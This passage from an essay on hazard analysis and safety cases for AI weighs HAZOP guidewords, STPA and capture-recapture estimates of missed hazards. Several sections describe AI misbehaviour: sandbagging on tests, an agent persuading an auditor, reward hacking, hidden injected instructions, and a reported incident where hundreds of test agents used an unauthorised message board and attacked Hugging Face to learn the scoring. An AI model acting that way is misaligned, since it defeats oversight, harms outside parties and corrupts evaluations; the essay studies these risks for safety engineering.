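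McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) give much the same explanation in a footnote to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They write that the idea of a deviation works "up to a point" for conventional systems because those systems have a tight scope, so engineers can state what they are deviating from. They describe extending the idea to general-purpose AI as speculative and say it needs conceptual and experimental work. Their reasoning supports the argument above, but it is only a conjecture.

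A test would require people to classify the same failures twice, first with a vague intent and then with a detailed one, and count how many moved out of "other than". Nobody seems to have published one. Some evidence suggests, though, that a longer specification would not settle every case. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently reviewed possible omissions from 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 of the new tool's ten top suggestions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.84, so they disagreed about roughly half of the omissions that either accepted. Deciding what matters in a whole hospital stay is harder than listing current drugs, and two trained people with the same instructions can still disagree about whether "part of" applies.

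### Rates, and behaviour under test

Some failures do not appear in any single output. Suppose a model advises 30% of men with mild stomach pain to see a doctor, but only 20% of women with the same symptoms. Each reply could be reasonable, since a doctor might give either answer. The deviation is the difference between the rates, and "less" describes it only if the team has listed equal treatment as an element. *One note in three* reports a milder case, in which several notes from one scribe described a patient as female although nobody had stated the patient's sex. Any one of these guesses might be right by luck, so it takes several to suggest a pattern.

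Rare errors cause a different difficulty. In the refuelling example, a team could judge from the heights of the two tanks whether fuel would siphon back. No drawing tells a team how often a language model will leave out a drug, so the team has to rely on trials. If the model makes an error with probability p in each summary, and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in n summaries is

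(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an error occurs once in 1,000 summaries, a trial of 100 summaries has about a 90% chance of missing it. The hospital would need to test about 3,000 summaries to reduce that chance to 5%, or about three million if the error occurs once in a million. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers in other industries sometimes aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, while in some evaluations tens of percent of attempts to bypass language models' safeguards succeeded. They add that the acceptable rate depends on how people use the model.

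Trials are also less useful if the model behaves differently when someone is testing it. The team can easily record this on a worksheet by listing "same behaviour in testing and in use" as part of the intent and applying "less" to the model's caution in use, which gives a clear deviation. Deciding whether the deviation is credible is harder, because the team would normally look at test results, which it now has reason to doubt.

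*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* considers this problem in a trial about a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write some of its code. One participant recorded that if the agent can deliberately underperform on tests, every statement about its abilities has an error that nobody can measure. The proposed safety argument therefore depends on checking the code the agent produces and on physical safeguards in the robots, neither of which requires the company to know how capable the agent is.

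### Recent hazard analyses of AI systems

Several researchers have applied systematic hazard analysis to generative models since 2024, but they have mostly chosen STPA, with its four types of unsafe command, over HAZOP. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against HAZOP because it "assumes well-defined process nodes with clear design intent". They were studying AI agents that write code inside the company that developed them, and they also needed a method that could handle conflict between an agent and its overseers.

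STPA still needs a specification, because its users must first agree on which losses to prevent. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used it where people agree on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft crash. People often disagree about the harms of AI. Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems, including programs that generate images for artists' storyboards, and found that its steps still worked with some adaptation. For a conversation, listing a few unacceptable outcomes may well be easier than describing every good answer, but agreeing to list flattery would be harder because many users enjoy it.

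The most detailed example for a language model is by Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. An AI company uses an agent that it does not fully trust to run research experiments, and wants to stop the agent from sending out confidential code. Mylius went through STPA's four types for each command in the system and then looked for causes. The findings included:

- staff delay a shutdown because they are under pressure to finish important research;
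- a command to clear the agent's memory does not work because of a bug;
- the agent persuades a human auditor to approve something suspicious.

These findings are useful, and the first and third involve people and organisations that a test of the model alone would not cover. But the findings match the prompts only loosely. Mylius files the mistaken audit under "providing causes hazard", although requesting an audit was right and the mistake was in the auditor's answer. The four types seem to have prompted ideas, much as guidewords do. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and he did not compare it with another method.

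Carlucci and colleagues used STPA together with two related methods. The STPA prompts led them to identify the case where a command to stop an agent comes only after the agent has done harm. Another method, which compares published safety policies with what a complete system of control would need, produced about 50 findings. One was that the policies named somebody who could expand the use of a model but nobody who could reduce it.

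Their third method looks for ordinary variations that add up to a serious problem without any single part failing. It yielded two possible problems. A reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before its code may check only whether the code matches the explanation, and when a company upgrades its model, the monitoring may still suit the old one. Neither problem requires a component to depart from its own intent, so both resemble the explosion at Moerdijk more than a missing drug. A HAZOP team could find the second if it listed "monitoring suits the current model" as an element.

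The analysts relied on public documents, so they do not know whether these problems occur in any real company. They also used language models to suggest scenarios and describe the results as candidates rather than a complete list. A separate study, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), applies STPA to tools that use language models for hazard analysis.

### Prompting a deviation or labelling it afterwards

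We can ask whether guidewords would have helped in an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents' cybersecurity skills and intended to keep the agents separate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

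These events are easy to label afterwards, but neither label would have helped anyone foresee them the week before. The agents communicated "as well as" working on their tasks, and they attacked something "other than" their assigned targets.

The guidewords could have helped a team foresee some parts of the incident more easily than others. Since OpenAI intended to isolate the agents, a team could have listed isolation as an element. Applying "no" to it gives "the agents are not isolated", which takes no imagination. The team would then have looked for causes and consequences. Agents sharing answers is a fairly obvious consequence, but hundreds of agents cooperating to attack another company to understand a scoring program is not. If the team had described only the agents' task, without mentioning isolation, the grid would have had no column for the answer sharing either.

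Mylius's 2025 analysis had already listed a similar hazard, an agent that "creates unauthorized communication channels". However, this came from a list of 18 hazards that he assumed at the start, not from STPA's four types, and his example was a connection to outside services, not to other agents. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called the incident "exactly what has been predicted". If so, the predictions came from people's theories about how AI agents might behave, which a study leader could have turned into specific questions.

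Past experience might also have helped. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter account of the same investigation, reports that OpenAI has since described agents using unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards. If the company knew about the boards by July, BSI's advice to search for earlier incidents with similar technology would have applied directly.

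The scribe that replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine is a contrasting case. A team that applied "other than" to the drug name would almost certainly have written "wrong drug", even without a theory of AI or knowledge of an earlier incident. It could then have recommended checking every drug in the note against the recording. The team would not have guessed nifedipine, but this check catches any substitute.

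People reconstructed both answers already knowing what had happened, and hindsight makes a deviation look easier to foresee. In a fairer test, teams would complete and date their worksheets before a company releases a system. Other people could then compare the worksheets with later incidents and record which guideword, if any, had produced a matching entry.

### Narrowing the use

Defenders of HAZOP can reply that "helpful and harmless" describes a node badly, and that a team should study a model only in a particular use. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* warns that a study's results may be questionable when its boundary is too broad or poorly defined. A narrower use can help, as with the summaries of newborn babies' stays, where clinicians supplied the fields and each field could serve as an element.

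McDermid and colleagues favour studying systems in context for similar reasons. They describe how hard it is to analyse a flat electric motor for cars without knowing whether a manufacturer will put one on each wheel or one on an axle. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

Narrowing the intent is the best of the replies where it is available, but it does not limit what the model can do. A model that should only list drugs might still follow an instruction hidden in a patient's record. The narrow intent makes this easier to classify, since any added text is now "as well as", but does not make it less likely to happen. Users may also start asking a hospital's summarising tool for advice, and the study would then no longer cover how they use it.

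### Writing a behavioural specification

For a general assistant, the developer could instead write down how the model should behave and use that document as the design intent. McDermid and colleagues describe an early version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which contained broad objectives such as benefiting humanity, rules such as protecting people's privacy, and default behaviours.

The guidewords are much easier to apply to a rule like this than to "harmless". "Part of" could lead a team to consider a model that protects the user's privacy but reveals details about the user's neighbour, and "more" could lead them to consider one that refuses to discuss a politician's public voting record. The objective of benefiting humanity is much less useful, because nobody can list its parts or say how much benefit would be too little.

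A specification also needs rules for resolving conflicts. If one rule requires the model to follow the developer's instructions and another requires it to be honest with users, the model will break one of them when a developer tells it to hide a fee. The team can record a deviation either way, but won't learn which behaviour would be right. If the specification ranks its rules by priority, the team can treat that ranking as an element and apply "reverse" to it.

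The greater risk is a mistake in the document itself. If it asks the model to be agreeable and sets no limit, flattering the café owner matches the intent, so no guideword would apply to the praise. The team might still find the problem if another rule required honest advice.

### Adding words for AI

The third reply is to give common AI failures their own guidewords. McDermid and colleagues suggest "GPAI deviation classes" (GPAI means general-purpose AI), such as distributional shift, where a model meets conditions unlike those in its training, and reward hacking, where it satisfies the measure of success without doing what people wanted. They compare these classes to the physics of failure, because each is a general mechanism of failure rather than a specific one. A team would still have to interpret the classes for each use. For a self-driving car trained in France, for example, the team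 would ask whether German road signs differ in size or meaning.

Many candidate words name causes of deviations. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists fifteen, including prompt injection (which includes hidden instructions) and loss of context. "Loss of context" would have been a poor name for a missed allergy, but it might have helped a team see why the Gemini models overlooked allergies in long records. Such words may therefore be most useful once the team has identified a deviation and is looking for its causes.

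Real incidents can suggest which guidewords to spend the most time on. *RealHarm* (2025) built its categories from published failures of language models, and more than a third of those failures were misinformation or fabrication. Hidden or malicious instructions were less common but could do disproportionate harm to the organisation concerned, so a study leader should not choose guidewords by frequency alone.

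The incident at Hugging Face is a small test of this reply, because a suitable word already existed. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rated earlier incidents by deceptiveness and by "overreach", meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope. Its examples of overreach include breaking out of a restricted environment and using resources the agent was not supposed to have. A team that applied "overreach" to the cybersecurity test could well have thought of an agent attacking an outside computer. But the definition covers what one agent does, so it is less useful for hundreds of agents working together.

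Adding new words does not remove the catch-all either. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* divides medical "hallucination" into seven categories, such as outdated facts, invented references and unsafe recommendations. The seventh is "other inaccuracies". This is sensible, since the first six are much more informative than "hallucination" and the researchers need a category for whatever remains.

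The guidewords for safety decisions in the robotics trial include no general catch-all, but one entry in the participants' record of what they did not fully understand plays a similar role. This entry covers the range of unexpected behaviours of a coding agent, which the participants recorded as "non-enumerable failure modes". The proposed response is to limit the damage any failure could do. The participants also found omissions by comparing their argument with official guidance on dishonest employees. They had not considered that an agent might influence the company's staff or help an employee who already meant harm. None of their six guidewords had produced either idea, but the researchers had designed the guideword exercise without yet trying it.

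## What a safety case can claim when a catch-all remains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers often build one on the results of a HAZOP. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang et al., 2021) starts with an extended HAZOP, continues with fault trees, and then works out how reliable each learned component has to be. A deviation that the HAZOP misses gets no fault tree and no reliability target, so the safety case will leave it out even if every later step is correct.

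A safety case therefore needs a claim about how thorough the HAZOP was, and engineers tend to word this claim too strongly. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems with learned components, and one includes the claim that the hazard analysis "identifies all relevant scenarios". The suggested evidence includes minutes of review meetings, simulation results and incident reports, which can show that people looked for scenarios but not that they found them all. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that completeness is generally hard to demonstrate, but say it is still important to show that the team used all reasonable means to achieve it. Evidence can support this weaker claim because it is about how the team searched.

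### A claim in three parts

A reviewer can test a coverage claim more easily if the safety case divides it into three:

1. The elements on the worksheet cover every relevant aspect of the stated design intent.
2. The team applied every named guideword to every element and recorded the result.
3. The team then searched for anything else in a stated way, with a stated result.

Here "other than" is a named guideword meaning substitution, and the catch-all has a separate row called "anything else". The table shows how the claims might look for the refuelling example, and its details are invented.

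| Subject | Overclaiming | Defensible | What would refute the defensible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | "The study considered every aspect of the refuelling" | "Every requirement in issue 3 of the transfer procedure has a matching element" | A requirement with no element |
| Named guidewords | "The guidewords ensure complete coverage" | "The team applied all eleven words to all elements and recorded each result" | A combination with no result |
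| Anything else | "No other hazards remain" | "Two teams searched separately for two hours each and found ten more deviations, only one of them in common. We estimate that about ten remain" | Records that do not match this account, or a third team that finds 30 more |

A reviewer can test the elements by going through the procedure line by line. If the procedure requires the ships to stay within reach of the hose and nobody listed the distance between them, the claim is false. The reviewer could also ask a crew member to list what a good transfer involves before seeing the worksheet, which may reveal requirements that nobody wrote down. If the intent is as loose as "helpful and harmless", the reviewer has very little to check the elements against.

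A reviewer can check the claim about named guidewords by counting. Four elements and eleven guidewords make 44 combinations, so the claim is false if the worksheet has only 43 results. The team has to record every combination, because a record by exception would not show that one was missed. A team can fill in a cell without thinking, so the reviewer should also pick a few cells and have someone else work through them.

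Nobody can count the cells for "anything else", so the claim has to describe the search. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) give an example from mathematics in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, a study of volunteers shortening an enormous computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One of the researchers had deleted eight pieces of the proof after a text search found no use of them. At least one was in use, but the search pattern missed it because its name came after a dot. The deletion broke the build, and the same researcher restored six of the eight pieces minutes later. A reviewer might have spotted the mistake from the search pattern, but not from "no uses found" alone.

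The defensible wording claims less, so a reviewer can be more confident in it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, discuss this trade-off for the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They examined a fragment of a safety case for the claim that a model cannot give attackers dangerous help with hacking. All seven components of the fragment have to hold, so the researchers needed about 99.3% confidence in each for 95% confidence in the whole (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95).

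The same arithmetic applies to the coverage claim. Suppose a reviewer is 98% sure about the elements, 99% sure about the named guidewords, and 50% sure that nothing else remains. If these judgements are independent, the reviewer should be only about 49% sure of complete coverage. If the safety case replaces the last claim with the claim that two teams searched as described and found ten deviations, the reviewer might be 99% sure of that, which raises overall confidence to 96%. This increase comes entirely from claiming less and does not make the refuelling safer, so the safety case still has to explain why the deviations that nobody found are tolerable.

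### Promoting recurring finds to named words

The simplest evidence about the search is a record of what it found. For each find, the team should note the element, the deviation and what made someone think of it. The team can then sort the finds by what would have caught them earlier:

- Rust in the fuel already falls under "as well as", so that word failed to prompt the team. The leader could add "What solids could be in the fuel?" to the plan for that word.
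- Ships drifting apart had no matching element. The leader should add the distance between them and apply all the guidewords to it.
- Static charge came up at the filter, and later at the hose and the tank. It is worth promoting to a guideword of its own.

Static charge arguably falls under "as well as" too, so promoting it to a guideword helps prompt the team but does little to support the classification claim. The safety case should state the rule for promotion, such as "any kind of deviation that turns up at two nodes", and confirm that the team went back and applied each promoted word to the nodes it had already finished.

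If promotion works, teams that later study similar systems should find fewer new deviations under "anything else". Suppose teams in three successive refuelling studies find ten, six and two there. This is some evidence that the named words now cover the recurring problems, but only if the teams searched equally hard. A team might also find fewer because it was tired, or because its leader expected little from the last row after such a long list. The trend would also be weak evidence about a ship that runs on a new kind of fuel.

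### Estimating what two teams both missed

A second team can provide stronger evidence. The estimate for the two British defence contractors multiplied their totals and divided by the overlap. This fails if the teams have nothing in common, because it means dividing by zero, and it can be badly biased when the numbers are small. The Chapman estimator corrects for this by adding one to each number. If the teams find a and b deviations and share m of them, the estimated total is

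N = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

Suppose two teams study the refuelling separately and keep their finds under the named guidewords apart from the rest.

| | Named guidewords | Anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Found by team A (a) | 24 | 6 |
| Found by team B (b) | 20 | 5 |
| Found by both (m) | 16 | 1 |
| Found by at least one team | 28 | 10 |
| Estimated total (N) | 25 × 21 / 17 − 1 ≈ 30 | 7 × 6 / 2 − 1 = 20 |
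| Estimated number unseen | about 2 | 10 |

Each team's findings can be used to estimate how much the other missed. Under the named guidewords, team A found 16 of team B's 20 deviations, or 80%. If A also found about 80% of all the deviations, the 24 it found suggest a total of about 30. Under "anything else", A found only one of B's five, so it probably missed most of the deviations in that category.

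Subtracting the deviations that somebody found leaves a simpler formula for the number unseen:

(a − m)(b − m) / (m + 1).

The two factors in the numerator are the numbers of deviations that each team found and the other missed. The result is 8 × 4 / 17, or about 1.9, for the named guidewords and 5 × 4 / 2, or 10, for the rest.

The safety case should keep deviations found under the named guidewords separate from those found under "anything else". Adding them together gives the teams totals of 30 and 25, with 17 in common. The formula then gives about 6 unseen deviations instead of 12, because the large overlap under the named guidewords outweighs the small one under "anything else".

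The estimate for "anything else" is also very sensitive to a single matching decision. If a reviewer decides that two differently worded finds are the same, the overlap rises from one to two and the estimated number unseen falls from 10 to 4. If the reviewer decides that the single match was a mistake, the estimate rises to 30. The same changes would move the estimate for the named guidewords only between about 1 and 3. A safety case should therefore give a range as well as a single number. *Two-Way Capture-Recapture Methods with Emphasis on the Bootstrap* tests ways of calculating such ranges by repeated resampling, and finds that one of them remains fairly accurate when the two sources are moderately dependent.

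### Why the estimate can be wrong

The estimate allows one team to be better than the other, but it relies on four assumptions:

- both teams study the same system with the same intent;
- a find by one team makes the same find by the other neither more nor less likely;
- the deviations within a class are about equally easy to find;
- every find is a real deviation, and the reviewer matches the two lists correctly.

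As with the two contractors, blind spots that both teams share make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 20 deviations to find, ten obvious and ten obscure. Each team finds nine obvious ones and one obscure one, and the teams have eight finds in common, all obvious. Because they overlap so much on the obvious deviations, the formula gives 2 × 2 / 9, or less than one deviation remaining. In fact eight remain, all of them obscure.

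Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one team consists of corrosion specialists and the other of ship's crew, they may share few finds because they looked for different things. False finds also raise the estimate, because the other team never repeats them, so they add to the total but not to the overlap. Takamatsu and colleagues compare them to the "ghosts" that biologists create when they misread a genetic sample and record an animal that does not exist. When they compared a text search with a complete list, about 82% of the search's results were correct and the estimate was 1.22 times the true number, which matches the expected ratio of 1/0.82. In the refuelling example, if two of the finds that only team A made under "anything else" turn out to be impossible, the estimate falls from 10 unseen deviations to 6.

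A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking, once someone has checked that the finds are real and the lists match, but a low estimate is much weaker evidence that the search is finished.

### Tests on software inspections

Software engineers have used these estimates since the early 1990s to decide whether to inspect a document again. Their experience is useful because researchers sometimes know how many defects a document really contains.

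Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, used data from inspections by NASA professionals of requirements documents with known defects. For every possible group of two or more inspectors, they compared capture-recapture estimates of the number of defects with the known total. The typical estimate was too low. No method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best methods had a typical error of 5% to 16%. The true errors may have been somewhat larger, since the known totals leave out any defect that nobody noticed.

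Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that capture-recapture estimates were too low, because real inspections do not fully meet the method's assumptions. They improved the results by dividing the defects into groups and adjusting for past experience. This is another reason not to combine the named guidewords with "anything else".

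El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, were more positive about using only two people. They simulated 48 kinds of inspection 1,000 times each, with 30 defects every time, and the Chapman estimator was the best of six methods. But they were mainly testing whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting again, which is easier than getting the number right. In one of their examples, inspectors find 20 of 30 defects and the estimate is 24. The estimate is 20% too low, but if the organisation requires inspectors to find at least 57% of defects, the document passes whether the total is taken as 24 or 30. The simulated inspectors worked independently once the difficulty of each defect was fixed, so the test did not include blind spots that come from shared training.

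These results suggest using the estimate to decide whether to search again, without putting much trust in the number itself. In the refuelling example, the teams found about 94% of the estimated total under the named guidewords, but only 50% under "anything else". That 50% is below the 57% average for code inspections in a review that El-Emam and Laitenberger cite, and a team studying fuel transfers should probably aim higher than 57%.

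All this evidence comes from software documents, and a deviation in a plant may be harder to recognise than a defect in a specification. Even in software, practical experience with these methods is limited. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* concluded that most research had gone into evaluating the methods and that engineers needed more experience of applying them.

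The estimate also does not measure how serious the unseen deviations are, and if ten remain, one could be a fire. Besides searching again, the designers could add protection that does not depend on knowing the cause, such as a stop button on each ship, or allow refuelling only in calm water and daylight. The safety case would then rest partly on limiting the harm from deviations that nobody has thought of.

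### Unlisted risks in frontier AI

Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models have had less to report about their searches. According to Mylius, the safety frameworks that several companies had published by 2025 mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic method of identifying hazards. Without a list of prompts, a reviewer cannot check whether a company applied every one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should identify in a frontier system, so there is no agreed list of events to start from either.

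Barrett and colleagues recommend asking outsiders to find flaws in the safety case, because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. The outsiders could also be the second team in an overlap estimate, if they search before reading the developer's list. Barrett and colleagues also propose using language models as a panel of experts to assign probabilities to parts of the argument. This makes the judgements easier to reproduce, but they would not be independent if the models shared blind spots.

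The EU has gone further by making the search for unlisted risks a duty for companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with part of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) covers the most advanced models and their "systemic" risks, roughly those that arise from the most advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

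Companies must also look beyond these four by compiling a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "society as a whole", then deciding which are systemic. "Society as a whole" is broad enough to be a catch-all, but the search has some structure because companies must consider past incidents, near misses and information about similar models. The chapter also gives a non-exhaustive list of possible sources of risk, including a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems. That entry would have been a much better prompt than "as well as" for identifying the agents' unauthorised message board.

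The code treats named and unlisted risks differently in some respects:

| | Four named risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Always required | Only if the company finds the risk and judges it systemic |
| Deciding what is acceptable | Measurable levels based on the model's capabilities | The same, or other criteria if such levels do not suit the risk |
| Reporting | Results of the analysis | Results of the analysis, and a description of how the company searched |

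The looser criteria are reasonable, since nobody can define measurable levels in advance for a risk that nobody has named. A company that identifies an unlisted risk must analyse it as it would a named one, with scenarios, tests and an estimate of probability and severity. This must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, but the code requires them only as part of analysing a risk that the company has already identified. They might reveal a different risk by chance, but a company that identified only the four named risks would have no duty to test for a fifth.

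The reporting duty comes close to requiring the claim that a team searched "in a stated way, with a stated result". Companies must also describe how they intend the model to behave, including how it should rank conflicting principles, so a reviewer can compare the list of risks with that description. But the code does not expressly require companies to report the risks they considered and rejected, or to have a second team repeat the search. If a report includes no unlisted risks, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the company found none or found several and decided that they were not systemic.

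The EU's AI Office receives the reports, so it could do some of this itself. If two companies have similar models, it could compare the unlisted risks each one found and estimate how many both missed. The estimate would probably be too low, because the companies read the same research and start from the same examples. The comparison would still show which risks keep recurring, and those would be good candidates for a fifth named risk. The experts who led the drafting have recommended regular reviews of the code, for example every two years, which would be an opportunity to add one.
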